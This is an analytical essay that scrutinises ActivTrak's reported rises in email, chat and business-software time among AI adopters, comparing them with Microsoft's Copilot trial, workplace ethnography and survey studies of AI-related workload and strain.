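Whatever caused the extra time in email and chat, the minutes had to come from somewhere. ActivTrak (2026) put the full panel's productive time in 2025 at 6 hours 36 minutes a day, up 19 minutes from 2023, so the starting level was 6 hours 17 minutes. Suppose the adopters began at about that level, and the measured categories together made up all of their productive time. The smallest category rose by 27%, so the total must have risen by at least as much:

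**6 h 17 min × 1.27 ≈ 7 h 59 min**

That is at least an extra hour and 42 minutes of computer work a day. Yet the panel's average workday fell from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. Eight hours of productive time in a workday of that length would leave about 45 minutes for lunch, breaks, phone calls and everything else away from the screen. Some people work like this, but it would be an extraordinary average for 10,584 people, and ActivTrak would surely have put it in the headline.

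### The panel's shorter day

The panel's two figures are compatible because ActivTrak's "workday" is the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer, including lunch and every other gap.

| Full panel, daily average | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 8 h 53 min | 8 h 44 min | −9 min |
| Productive time | 6 h 17 min | 6 h 36 min | +19 min |
| Rest of the workday | 2 h 36 min | 2 h 08 min | −28 min |

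Employees started at 7:48 a.m. on average instead of 8:02, finished a little over 20 minutes earlier, and spent 28 minutes less on everything outside productive software. Most of the time outside productive software is time away from the computer. According to ActivTrak, productive software accounted for 95% of screen time, which leaves about 20 minutes a day for unproductive and unclassified sites.

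ActivTrak calls the new workday "denser". Screen time did fill more of it, but people may not have been working harder. If a team replaces a meeting in a conference room with a video call, its recorded productive time goes up by the length of the meeting, although everyone does the same work. The length of the workday is also a poor guide to how much computer work people do. In the same report, employees who split a day between home and the office had the longest workdays of any location group, at 9 hours 45 minutes, but the lowest productive time.

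### Fitting the category figures into a day

A denser day can account for 19 extra minutes, but 102 are much harder to explain this way because they would take up about two thirds of the time the panel spent outside productive software in 2023. At least five other explanations could reconcile the figures, and they can be combined. ActivTrak's published material confirms only one, that the workday and category figures come from different people and periods, and leaves the other four open.

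The adopter sample is much smaller than the full panel. If every adopter gained 102 minutes of productive time and everyone else's time stayed the same, the panel's average would rise by less than seven minutes. The adopter and panel figures also cover different periods. For someone who adopted AI in July 2023, the "before" and "after" periods both fall within 2023, so the panel's 2023 average already includes about half of any lasting change.

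This explanation removes the contradiction between the two sets of figures, but it doesn't show how the adopters fitted everything into their workday. It also works only if those adopters were unusual. The share of the panel using AI rose from 53% to 80%. If each new user had gained 102 minutes, the panel's average productive time would have risen by about 28 minutes instead of 19, unless other people's fell. ActivTrak could resolve most of the puzzle by publishing the adopters' total productive time before and after adoption.

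Alternatively, the categories may cover only part of the day. ActivTrak does not say how many it measured. Suppose they took up 60 minutes a day and doubled to 120, while total productive time rose from 377 minutes to 396, as it did in the panel. Time in all other software would then have fallen from 317 minutes to 276. The report's statement that no category decreased could still be true if it refers only to the measured ones. If no other software lost any time, the measured categories could have started at no more than 70 minutes a day, because a 27% rise from 70 minutes adds 19 minutes, the entire increase in productive time.

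Large percentage increases can also come from small amounts of time. At the published rates, someone who starts with five minutes of email, four of chat and three of business management would end up with about 26 minutes in total, an increase of 14 minutes that fits easily into an ordinary day. But five minutes of email is very little for an office worker. And if the categories cover the whole day, small starting amounts can't explain how they all rose while the workday shortened. Sixty categories of about six minutes each still add up to more than six hours, and every one of them grew by at least 27%.

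If ActivTrak compared 180-day totals instead of daily averages, missing records from before adoption would inflate the increase in every category. Five or six missing weeks per person (27 of about 128 weekdays) would produce a 27% rise in each. This would explain only part of the larger increases. After correcting for the missing weeks, email would still be up 61%, chat 93% and business management 53%. The missing records would not affect the average workday length, because it is already a daily figure.

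The remaining possibility concerns how ActivTrak combined the results for different people. Here are two workers' minutes of email a day, with invented numbers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 10 | 40 | +300% |
| Second worker | 60 | 50 | −17% |
| Average of the two percentages | | | +142% |
| Total time | 70 | 90 | +29% |

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Averaging the percentages gives each worker equal weight, so a large percentage change from a low starting point dominates the average. Adding up the minutes gives more weight to heavy email users.

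Averaging percentage changes across employees can produce a rise in every category even when nobody works longer. Suppose one employee goes from 10 minutes of email and 40 of chat to 40 of email and 10 of chat, while a colleague does the reverse. Each still spends 50 minutes in total, and the pair's combined time in email and in chat is unchanged. But the average change is +112.5% for both email and chat, because a percentage increase has no upper limit while a decrease can't exceed 100%.

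Calculating the changes from individual percentages could make a big difference to the published figures, because people's tasks shift a good deal over a year. It would also explain why ActivTrak's table shows collaboration time rising only 5% while chat rose 145%, if the company calculated the first from total minutes and the second from individual percentages. Of the four unconfirmed explanations, this one seems the most promising. ActivTrak could easily check it by recalculating the changes from total minutes or publishing the median worker's change.

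### The panel's time budget

The full panel's figures limit how far a similar change could have spread, though they can't show what happened to the adopters. ActivTrak gives the 2025 level and the change since 2023 for productive time, collaboration and multitasking. Focused time is what remains of productive time after subtracting the other two.

| Minutes a day | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
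| Collaboration | 39 | 52 | +13 |
| Multitasking | 83 | 93 | +10 |
| Focused time | 255 | 251 | −4 |
| **Productive time** | **377** | **396** | **+19** |

The calculated fall of four minutes matches the one in ActivTrak's full report, which also shows collaboration growing from 10% of productive time to 13%.

Chat counts as collaboration, which grew by 13 minutes a day. If chat had risen by 145% across the whole panel and meetings had stayed the same, chat could have taken up only nine minutes a day in 2023. If chat had instead made up half of collaboration time, it would have grown from about 20 minutes to 48, leaving only four minutes a day for meetings in 2025, which is hard to believe.

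A large rise among new AI users alone would fit the figures more easily. If the additional 27% of employees who were using AI by 2025 had each gone from 20 minutes of chat to 49, the panel's average would have risen by about eight minutes, or well over half of the growth in collaboration. This is possible, but it leaves only five minutes for everything else that could have increased chat and meetings over two years, including any growth among people who already used AI.

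Email had even less room to grow. By default it counts as focused or multitasking time, and those two together grew by six minutes, from 338 to 344. If email had doubled from 30 minutes to about 61 across the panel, other software in those two groups must have lost about 25 minutes. The panel's figures are compatible with such a loss but do not show that it happened.

The panel also could not have made much room for extra routine work by cutting focused time, as Burleigh suggested, because its focused time fell by only four minutes a day. The 23-minute fall among AI users is still unexplained.

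### Longer days for AI users

ActivTrak's other publications seem to make the puzzle harder, because they repeatedly show AI users with longer workdays than non-users. The gap was 8 minutes in the previous year's edition. In the press release for that edition, ActivTrak (2025) reported that the average workday for all employees was 8 hours 44 minutes, 36 minutes shorter than two years earlier. The average finishing time had moved from 5:21 p.m. to 4:39 p.m.

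That edition covered 218,900 employees at 777 companies from January 2022 to December 2024, so its figures do not form a continuous series with the 2026 edition's. Its average workday of 8 hours 44 minutes is for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives the same figure for 2025. If the two editions are joined anyway, the workday shortened by 27 minutes between 2022 and 2023 and by only 9 over the next two years. AI tools took up about 0.1% of computer time in 2023, so they are unlikely to have caused most of the shortening.

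In late October 2026, ActivTrak (2026) published a much larger gap between the workdays of AI users and non-users. AI users averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours a day, depending on the group, and non-users averaged 7.6, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes (Gil, 2026, *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day*). The data came from 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between 1 April and 25 September 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Tech Times UK*).

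A panel's average workday can fall while AI users keep working longer days than everyone else. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | AI users' workday | Non-users' workday | Share using AI | Average workday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 h 10 min | 8 h 30 min | 50% | 8 h 50 min |
| 2025 | 8 h 50 min | 8 h 10 min | 80% | 8 h 42 min |

AI users' workdays are 40 minutes longer than other workers' in both years, but each group's average falls by 20 minutes, perhaps because employers have become stricter about working hours. The overall average falls by only 8 minutes because more people are now AI users, who have longer days. The overall average can fall while the gap stays the same because the gap depends on who is in each group at a given moment, not on how everyone's days change over time.

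The table would look the same whether AI lengthened people's days or people with long days were more likely to adopt AI. Both Gil and Patel mention the second possibility, and the way ActivTrak sorted people in October makes it more likely. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools, over at least five sessions, while light users spent less than 10 minutes. Someone at the computer for ten hours has more chances to reach any of these thresholds than someone there for six.

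If AI did add 48 to 90 minutes to each user's day, the growth in AI use from 53% to 80% should have lengthened the panel's average workday by about 13 to 24 minutes. Instead it fell by 9 minutes, so something else would have had to shorten it by 22 to 33 minutes. That is possible, since the 2025 edition recorded a fall of 36 minutes over two years, but it is a large assumption.

As Patel points out, the October figures also describe the span of the day rather than hours of active work. If an employee stops at 5 p.m. and asks ChatGPT one question at 8 p.m., the span grows by three hours even though the question takes perhaps two minutes.

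Patel's figures for after-hours work suggest that the heaviest AI users did not have the longest days. Heavy users spent 32.3% of their workday outside scheduled hours and non-users spent 31.9%, a difference of 18 minutes. For non-users, 31.9% of a 7.6-hour day is about 145 minutes. If heavy users had 9.1-hour days, their share would be 176 minutes, or 31 more than non-users. With 8.4-hour days it would be 163 minutes, or about 17 more, which is close to the published 18. So if these percentages are shares of the whole span of the workday, heavy users probably averaged about 8.4 hours, and people who used AI less had the 9.1-hour days.

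This would fit better with ActivTrak's mid-2026 update, in which the deepest AI users had shorter days than moderate users. But the two analyses still report very different workday lengths. The "workday spans" that Altemus gave for those two groups are both well over an hour shorter than the lowest average for AI users in October. They are also only 12 and 31 minutes longer than AI users' average productive time, which would leave little time for lunch. The update's "span" may actually be screen time, which averaged just under seven hours in the full panel.

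### Weekend work

If the average workday includes Saturdays and Sundays, a growing number of short weekend days could lower the average even as people worked more in total. ActivTrak reports a large rise in weekend work. Productive time per worker rose from 3 hours 10 minutes in 2023 to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2025 on Saturdays, and from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes on Sundays.

These must be averages for people who worked on those days. In the previous edition of its report, ActivTrak found that only 5% of employees worked on weekends, up 9% since 2023. Suppose 5 of every 100 employees work one weekend day each week. Together, the 100 employees then work 505 days a week, including 5 weekend days. If those weekend days are four hours shorter than weekdays, they lower the average workday by a little over two minutes.

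For weekend work to shorten the average workday by nine minutes, roughly another 20 employees in every 100 would have to start working a weekend day every week. Nothing in ActivTrak's data suggests a change on that scale. Weekend days also got longer, which would have raised the average slightly. Weekend work therefore explains almost none of the shorter workday, and probably less than two of the 19 extra minutes of productive time.

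ActivTrak wrote of the weekend figures in its 2026 report, "This isn't a story about a small group of workaholics," but it did not say what share of the panel worked on weekends, and 5% is a small group. The average time per weekend worker can also rise without anyone working longer. If people who used to check their email for ten minutes on a Saturday stop, or switch to their phones, the average is left with the people who work for half the day.

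Regular Saturday work could not explain the category figures either. An adopter who began working 4 hours 37 minutes every Saturday, on top of five average weekdays, would add about 14% to their weekly productive time, roughly half the smallest increase ActivTrak reported for any category.

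## What other studies found about email and messaging after AI adoption

Researchers at Microsoft have twice tracked office workers' email before and after they got an AI assistant, comparing them with other workers. In both studies, the workers with AI read less email. One study also found a small rise in overall communication, but neither found anything close to the doubling of email time that ActivTrak reported.

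### More activity, less email reading

The newer study, *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026), came out in August 2026. It used activity records from Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook, Teams and Word, at several large international companies. The AI system was almost certainly Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The main results are for people who used it more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adoption, a threshold of about once per working day.

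After subtracting the change in a comparison group, Counts found that these people's actions rose by 7.1% in communication applications and by 21.2% in productivity applications such as Word. Their work therefore shifted somewhat towards documents. Someone who had split their actions evenly between the two would have gone from 50% communication to 47%. Within communication applications, people read and organised less email but did more of other things.

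These figures count actions, whereas ActivTrak measures time, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a worker who used to answer ten emails in an hour might now answer twelve in 40 minutes with AI's help. ActivTrak would record the one-third fall in time but not the 20% rise in emails answered.

Even so, the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If time in email and chat at least doubled while actions rose by 7.1%, each action must have taken about 1.9 times as long (2.04 ÷ 1.071). AI-written messages may be longer and slower to read, but probably not by that much.

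The 7.1% figure also limits how far chat could have grown. If chat made up a fifth of these workers' communication actions and rose by 145%, as chat time did in ActivTrak's adopter sample, everything else, mostly email and meetings, would have had to fall by about 27% for the total to rise by only 7.1%. ActivTrak found that email time also doubled, which a shift from email to chat would not explain, though some people may well have moved conversations that way.

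The increases may be too high, because Counts selected heavy users by how often they used AI after adopting it. People with an unusually busy 20 weeks are more likely to pass 100 uses, so part of the increase comes from their workload unless the comparison group was equally busy. The same problem affects a second finding, that among people with 100 to 500 uses, those who used AI more also had larger increases in both kinds of activity. The fall in email reading is more convincing, since busier people would normally read more email.

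### The Copilot trial

The other study is the randomised Copilot trial of 7,137 workers. During Copilot's early rollout, companies could buy only a small number of licences. A firm that agreed to hand out 50 of its 300 licences at random had to put forward at least 100 suitable workers, each with a 50% chance of getting one. The firms were very large and mostly multinational. The workers were generally early or mid-career, in jobs such as analyst or project manager. Most firms kept their highest-priority people out of the trial because they didn't want to leave those people's access to chance.

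The first firm gave out its licences in September 2023 and the last in April 2024. The researchers followed each firm's workers for up to 24 weeks afterwards and had at least four months of earlier records. The results therefore describe the first version of Copilot, when hardly anyone's colleagues had it.

Two papers report the trial. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. The later paper covers all 7,137 workers at 66 firms and measures email time differently.

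| Per week | Average without Copilot | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading messages (first paper) | 2 h 50 min | −12 min (−7%) | −31 min (−18%) |
| Time in email sessions (later paper) | 11 h 39 min | −1 h 17 min (−11%) | −3 h 34 min (−31%) |
| Email sessions outside normal hours (later paper) | 2 h 11 min | −18 min | −50 min |
| Emails read (later paper) | 158 | −7 | −21 |
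| Email threads replied to (later paper) | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

The workers replied to about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting their inboxes. Dillon and colleagues found that licence holders also replied slightly sooner after opening a message, by 18 minutes on average. The later paper measures reply time from when the email arrives, and on that measure the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

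There is little doubt from the trial that offering people Copilot reduced their email time. Among everyone offered it, session time likely fell by between about 8% and 14%, which is far from a doubling.

### Two measures of email time

The first paper puts ordinary email time at just under three hours a week, and the later one puts it at almost twelve. Most of the same people are in both, so the difference comes from the definitions. The first paper adds up the time people spend reading individual messages. The later one groups messages into sessions, and a session ends when the person goes more than 15 minutes without reading an email.

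Suppose someone reads an email, spends ten minutes on a spreadsheet, and then opens another email. The later paper counts those ten minutes as part of an email session. The first paper leaves them out, and so would ActivTrak, because the spreadsheet was the active window. But ActivTrak would count time spent writing a new message in Outlook, which is not reading time. Its measure of email therefore probably falls between those of the two papers.

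The largest savings were among regular users, who saved over three and a half hours of session time but only about half an hour of reading time. Much of the difference probably comes from checking email less often. The later paper reports that Copilot users handled their email in fewer sessions, which would remove a lot of the time in between.

The researchers also measured "concentration time", meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day with no Outlook activity. Regular users gained almost four hours of it a week, while ActivTrak found that AI users lost 23 minutes of focused time a day, or nearly two hours a week. But the two measures have little in common, because ActivTrak's focused time includes uninterrupted email and leaves out chat, whereas concentration time leaves out email and can include chat.

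Both of the trial's measures could miss some email work. Someone who asks Copilot's chat window what a client wrote last week may not need to open the message, and the time they spend reading the answer doesn't count as email. This could make the savings look larger than they were, but the researchers have no figure for it.

### Being offered Copilot and using it

In an average week, only 38% of the people who got a licence used Copilot, and the figure ranged from 9% at one firm to 75% at another. The trial therefore has separate estimates for everyone offered the tool and for its regular users.

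Comparing regular users directly with the control group would undo the benefit of the lottery. The researchers instead took the average change among everyone offered Copilot and attributed all of it to the regular users. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The published figures imply that about 36% of licence holders were regular users:

**1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours**

The calculation assumes that a licence made no difference to anyone else. If occasional users also saved a few minutes, 3.6 hours is too high.

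A 2026 update to the later paper, which counts users more broadly, estimates that the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial saved about two hours a week. A news summary, Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, reports this as a cut of roughly 17%, and puts the saving for everyone offered Copilot at about 1.4 hours, or 12%. The estimate for everyone offered Copilot is the better one to rely on, because it hardly changed between versions, while the estimate for users fell by almost half.

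Microsoft's promotion of the trial blurs this distinction. According to its *AI Data Drop*, people with access to Copilot read six fewer emails a week, while heavy users read 18 fewer. The company took this as proof that the more people make AI a daily habit, "the more value they'll get out of it". But if Microsoft calculated the 18 as the research papers did, the figure tripled because the savings of everyone with access were attributed to about a third of them. The tripling would not show that a person who used Copilot three times as much would save three times as much.

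### Documents, meetings and habits that need colleagues

The evidence on documents weakened as the sample grew. Dillon and colleagues reported that regular users finished Word documents almost a day sooner, a 12% improvement. The later paper includes only people who already used Word a fair amount, and it accounts for the tendency of workers at the same firm to have busy and quiet weeks together. The estimated saving for regular users is about 10 hours out of 187, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The exception was documents that more than one person worked on, which regular users finished about three days sooner than the usual 12 days.

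In the first paper, regular users edited only 3.9% more Word, Excel and PowerPoint files than they would have otherwise. Counts found a much larger rise of 21.2% in productivity actions. Copilot may have become more useful for writing by the time of that study, or people may do more to each file. Some of the gap could also arise because the people who used Copilot were already busier.

Time in Teams meetings did not change on average, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than in any other application. But the results differed widely between firms. At six firms with a statistically significant increase, workers with Copilot spent 26 more minutes a week in meetings, while at firms with a significant decrease they spent 25 fewer. Selecting firms by their results tends to exaggerate the changes. One customer said a team that used to take turns writing sections of a document now holds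 a meeting about the topic, and Copilot drafts the document from the transcript.

The later paper offers two explanations for why email time fell and meeting time did not. One is that when AI makes a task quicker or more useful, people may do more of it, as the team in the example did. The other is that workers can change some habits on their own, such as how quickly they skim an inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to change others, such as the length of a weekly team meeting.

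The researchers found more support for the second explanation. Workers with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which they could decide for themselves, but they spent as much time in recurring meetings as before. They also did not become the main author of more documents, a shift that would usually mean a change in who does what. The faster progress on shared documents fits this explanation less well, but the researchers suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits, which a person can still do alone.

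Chat depends on colleagues even more than email does, so it would have been a good test of this idea. The researchers had some chat data and used it to identify each worker's closest colleagues, but neither paper reports whether people with Copilot sent more messages or spent more time in chat.

### The studies beside ActivTrak's figures

| | ActivTrak's adopter sample | Counts | Copilot trial |
|---|---|---|---|
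| AI tool | Any AI tool | Assistant in Microsoft 365, probably Copilot | Copilot |
| People | 10,584 AI users at 376 organisations | People with over 100 AI uses in 20 weeks, at several large companies | 7,137 workers at 66 large firms |
| Unit | Time in the active window | Actions | Time, worked out from when people open emails |
| Comparison group | None published for email or chat | Yes | Yes, chosen by lottery |
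| Email | +104% | Less reading and organising | −11% for everyone offered it; −31% for regular users |
| Chat | +145% | No separate figure; all communication +7.1% | No figure |
| Business software | +94% | No figure | No figure |

There seems to be no comparable study of accounting, personnel or other business-management software. The nearest evidence is a two-year study, cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), in which programmers using an AI tool that completes lines of code did more core coding and less project management. This is the opposite of what ActivTrak found and resembles the shift towards individual work in the Microsoft 365 data. But managing a software project has little in common with approving expenses or running a payroll, so ActivTrak's 94% figure remains unchecked.

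Other 2026 studies based on activity logs do not fill the gaps either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* counts code changes, *AI in the Enterprise* describes what people use Copilot Chat for, and *How Copilot Changed the Pace of Work in Word* (Verma, Suri and Counts, 2026) covers documents.

### Whether the results conflict

All of these measurements could be accurate, because they cover different people, tools and years. But they are much harder to reconcile if AI caused the doubling in ActivTrak's sample.

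The choice of tool probably explains part of the gap. Copilot can cut reading time directly by searching a worker's mailbox and summarising long threads. Someone who pastes text into a separate chatbot gets much less help with reading. This difference could explain a smaller saving among ActivTrak's adopters, or none at all, but it doesn't explain the doubling.

Light AI use makes an effect that large even less likely. In ActivTrak's *AI adoption maturity data*, over 84% of the workforce was in the two lowest stages in the second quarter of 2026. The higher of the two covers people who use AI sporadically, or regularly but for little time. If the adopter sample was similar, many of its members used AI less than the people in the Microsoft 365 study, yet their communication grew far more.

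The trial compares workers with and without Copilot, but most of them could also use other AI tools such as ChatGPT. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that about a third of the developers it had first classed as never adopting AI had submitted AI-written code. Reclassifying them and correcting other people's adoption dates raised the estimated effect by about a sixth. The Copilot trial could be biased in either direction. It understates the time AI can save if ChatGPT also saves time on email. But if ChatGPT creates extra email, control workers who used it because they lacked Copilot would make Copilot look better than it is.

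The kind of employer also affects how much email time can grow. ActivTrak's full panel averages about 150 monitored employees per organisation, while the trial included only very large firms. Office workers at a multinational may already spend so much time on email that it could hardly double. If the trial's participants had doubled their session time, they would have spent more than 23 hours a week on email. People at a small business might start from a few minutes a day, which leaves far more room for an increase.

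Industry is a less likely explanation, because licence holders spent less time reading email in every industry for which Dillon and colleagues published separate results. The reductions ranged from about 7 minutes a week in professional services to 14 in retail and consumer goods. Construction and manufacturing firms, where office software might matter less, had a reduction of 10 minutes.

The same paper helps test another possible explanation for ActivTrak's result, that many of its adopters had just become managers. At the firms that shared job titles, managers in the control group spent 221 minutes a week reading email, 41% more than the 157 minutes other staff spent. A gap of that size would not have doubled the reading time of ActivTrak's adopters, even if all of them had been promoted.

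A bigger limitation of the trial is that, like any comparison between colleagues, it can't detect extra AI-written email that reaches both groups. Few people had Copilot at the time, so there was probably little of this extra email. The researchers found no significant difference in results between workers with more Copilot users among their close colleagues and those with fewer. But even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average.

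Many more people now have Copilot. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot licences grew more than sevenfold in a year, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). AI systems that act without a prompt could add more messages, and they also make AI use harder to count. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that its method of measuring adoption assumes a human starts each interaction, which is true of chat assistants but not of all AI systems.

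ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison would include this extra email, so some of the rise it found could be an effect of AI that the trial could not detect. The extra email probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because email from colleagues should also reach people who don't use AI, and across ActivTrak's full panel the two categories of time that include email grew by only six minutes a day between 2023 and 2025. The fall in email reading in the newer Microsoft 365 data also suggests that AI users still save time on their inboxes, although that study may also miss the effect of extra email if its comparison group worked alongside the AI users.

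Microsoft's trial is much better evidence than ActivTrak's figures of how an AI assistant affects its user's email. Microsoft's researchers used a lottery to decide who got Copilot, and they published results that do little to help sell it, such as no change in meeting time and weaker findings on documents. Still, Microsoft has a commercial interest in showing that Copilot saves time, just as ActivTrak has one in showing a need for measurement, and no independent team has repeated either company's analysis.

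Microsoft's researchers could also help explain ActivTrak's figures, because they have weekly records for thousands of people before and after they began using Copilot. If they published the before-and-after change for those users without subtracting the control group's change, that would show how far off a method like ActivTrak's can be.

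## Whether more time in applications means more work

Even if AI caused the whole rise in email, chat and business software, it would not follow that ActivTrak's adopters had more work. The company measured time in applications but drew a conclusion about workloads. Its argument runs like this:

1. After adopting AI, people spent more time in every category of application that ActivTrak measured.
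2. AI caused the increase.
3. More time in applications means more work.

Therefore, AI does not reduce workloads.

ActivTrak has evidence for the first premise but much less for the second, since it published no comparison group for these categories. It never argues for the third. The 25-term glossary in its report doesn't define "workload".

### Time, tasks, output and strain

"More work" can mean more hours, more tasks, more finished results or more strain, and these don't always rise together. Suppose an insurance claims handler's email time doubles from 30 minutes a day to 60. Here are three possible reasons, with invented numbers:

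| What changed | Emails handled | Claims settled | Minutes on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers start sending longer, AI-written emails | 20 → 20 | 10 → 10 | 30 → 30 |
| The handler takes over a colleague's claims | 20 → 40 | 10 → 20 | 30 → 60 |
| Customers email instead of calling | 20 → 40 | 10 → 10 | 30 → 0 |

ActivTrak would record a 100% rise in email time in each case. In the first, the handler spends longer to get the same result. In the second, the handler does twice as much work and settles twice as many claims. In the third, the handler spends an hour a day dealing with customers before and after, so the amount of work hasn't changed. None of these numbers measures strain, since twenty angry emails can be more tiring than forty routine ones.

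ActivTrak often treats time as if it were output. When the full panel's productive time rose by 19 minutes while its workday got shorter, ActivTrak described this as "more output in less time". Mauch, ActivTrak's head of research, said in the March press release that AI is increasing "the speed and density of how work happens". But speed means tasks per hour, and ActivTrak doesn't count tasks. If people did the same tasks faster, their time in applications would fall.

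### Three explanations of how AI adds work

Landymore quotes Mauch's explanation that people immediately fill the time AI saves with other work. If AI saves time, people should either spend less time on some activity or finish each task faster. ActivTrak found no activity that took less time, so the savings would have to come from faster tasks within the categories. If AI halved the time people spent on each email, for example, they would have to handle about four times as many for their total email time to double.

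Aruna Ranganathan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI makes extra tasks feel "easy and accessible", so people take on more of them. If she is right, people should spend more time in software they rarely used before. A designer who starts writing code will spend time in a code editor and in chat with the engineers who check it. A team leader who starts preparing the team's budget will spend more time in accounting software. Time in email should rise less, unless the new tasks involve people outside the company.

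Cal Newport compares AI to the arrival of email. Sending an email was easier than sending a fax, so people sent far more messages and filled their days with answering them. If AI makes messages easier to write, time in email and chat should rise again, including for colleagues who don't use AI but have to reply. In his post, Newport instead suggests that AI may multiply small tasks as email multiplied messages. People go back and forth with chatbots and produce memos and slides that are often too sloppy to be useful. Neither idea gives much reason to expect time in personnel or accounting software to double, and Newport says it is "not quite clear" why AI has this effect.

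| | Email | Chat | Business software | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauch: saved time goes into other work | Up only if people handle many more emails | Up if the other work involves colleagues | Up if the other work is administrative | Number of tasks and time per task |
| Ranganathan: extra tasks feel easy | Up a little | Up, from asking for help and checking work | Up, mostly in unfamiliar programs | Number of different applications each person uses |
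| Newport: cheap messages lead to more messages | Up sharply | Up sharply | Little change | Messages sent, and colleagues' email time |

ActivTrak's percentages don't show which of these explanations is right. The 94% rise in time spent in business software is some evidence that Newport's explanation is incomplete, but either of the other two could account for a rise in all three categories. ActivTrak could learn more from records it already has by counting how many applications each adopter used before and after, or by checking whether email time also rose for colleagues who hadn't adopted AI. It can't properly test its head of research's explanation because it has no count of tasks.

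### Eight months at a technology company

Ranganathan's view comes from a study with Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at Berkeley. They described it in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article that the American Association for Physician Leadership republished. From April to December 2025, they studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

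Ranganathan and Ye found that work intensified in three ways. First, people took on tasks that used to belong to others. Product managers and designers wrote code, and researchers did engineering work. This made more work for the engineers, who had to correct AI-assisted code and coach the colleagues who had produced it, often in Slack or at someone's desk. Second, people worked during what had been breaks, sending prompts at lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks. Third, they kept more tasks going at once, for example by writing code themselves while AI produced another version.

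One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers, "you don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more." Several others said they felt more productive but no less busy. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business in an interview that people described momentum and new abilities when they talked about using AI in the moment, but some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

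This study is better evidence of extra work than ActivTrak's category figures, because the researchers could see which tasks people had added and ask them why. But it covers one company, in an industry where AI is unusually useful, and has no comparison group. The article gives no figures for hours, tasks or output, so readers can't tell how large the increase was.

The evidence for long-term harm is weaker still. Ranganathan and Ye warned that a growing workload can lead to burnout, mistakes and lower-quality work. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, wrote that their study had found more burnout and a drag on efficiency "in the long run". But Ranganathan and Ye's article presents these mainly as risks, and the study's eight months are a short time to observe long-run effects.

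ActivTrak's software would record only part of what the researchers saw. A prompt sent at lunch adds a minute or two to time in AI tools and nothing to time in email. An engineer's review in Slack adds to chat time, but the same conversation at a desk leaves almost no record. The study therefore supports the idea that AI can add work, but it gives little reason to expect email time to double.

### The strain of supervising AI

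Work can also become more demanding without taking longer. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or slower decisions.

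The 14% includes anyone who had felt this way even once, because respondents were asked whether they had *ever* felt it. They also had to attribute the feeling to AI, which may be hard to judge. The rate varied a lot by job, with 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources and 18% in software development, but only about 9% among managers and leaders, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

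Supervising AI seems to be the most tiring part of working with it. People whose jobs involved a lot of this supervision reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people with little of it. The researchers found that brain fry was also more likely when people felt AI had increased their workload. They explained that these employees have to watch more tools and results "in the same amount of time".

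ActivTrak would miss this kind of intensification, because it records the same hour whether someone spends it checking the work of four AI agents or reading one report. Workloads could therefore have grown even if ActivTrak had found no increase in any category.

People with demanding jobs may be more likely to have AI tools to supervise, so the survey doesn't show that supervising AI caused the fatigue. Rogelberg reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others, but a stressful job could cause both the brain fry and the intention to quit. The researchers also found that people who used AI to replace routine tasks had less burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. The effect on strain probably depends on whether AI takes over a dull task or gives people something new to check.

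A larger survey by the same firm, BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), found that enjoyment and strain can go together. Of the regular AI users among its 11,749 respondents, 67% said they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, and 41% reported more mental strain. Just over half of all respondents said they now spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output. Both publications recommend that companies reorganise around AI, and BCG sells advice on how to do that.

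### Time saved and taken as leisure

The best evidence that AI reduces work comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea and weighted the answers to represent the national workforce. About half of workers (51.8%) had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Those who had used it in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the reduction was 1.4%.

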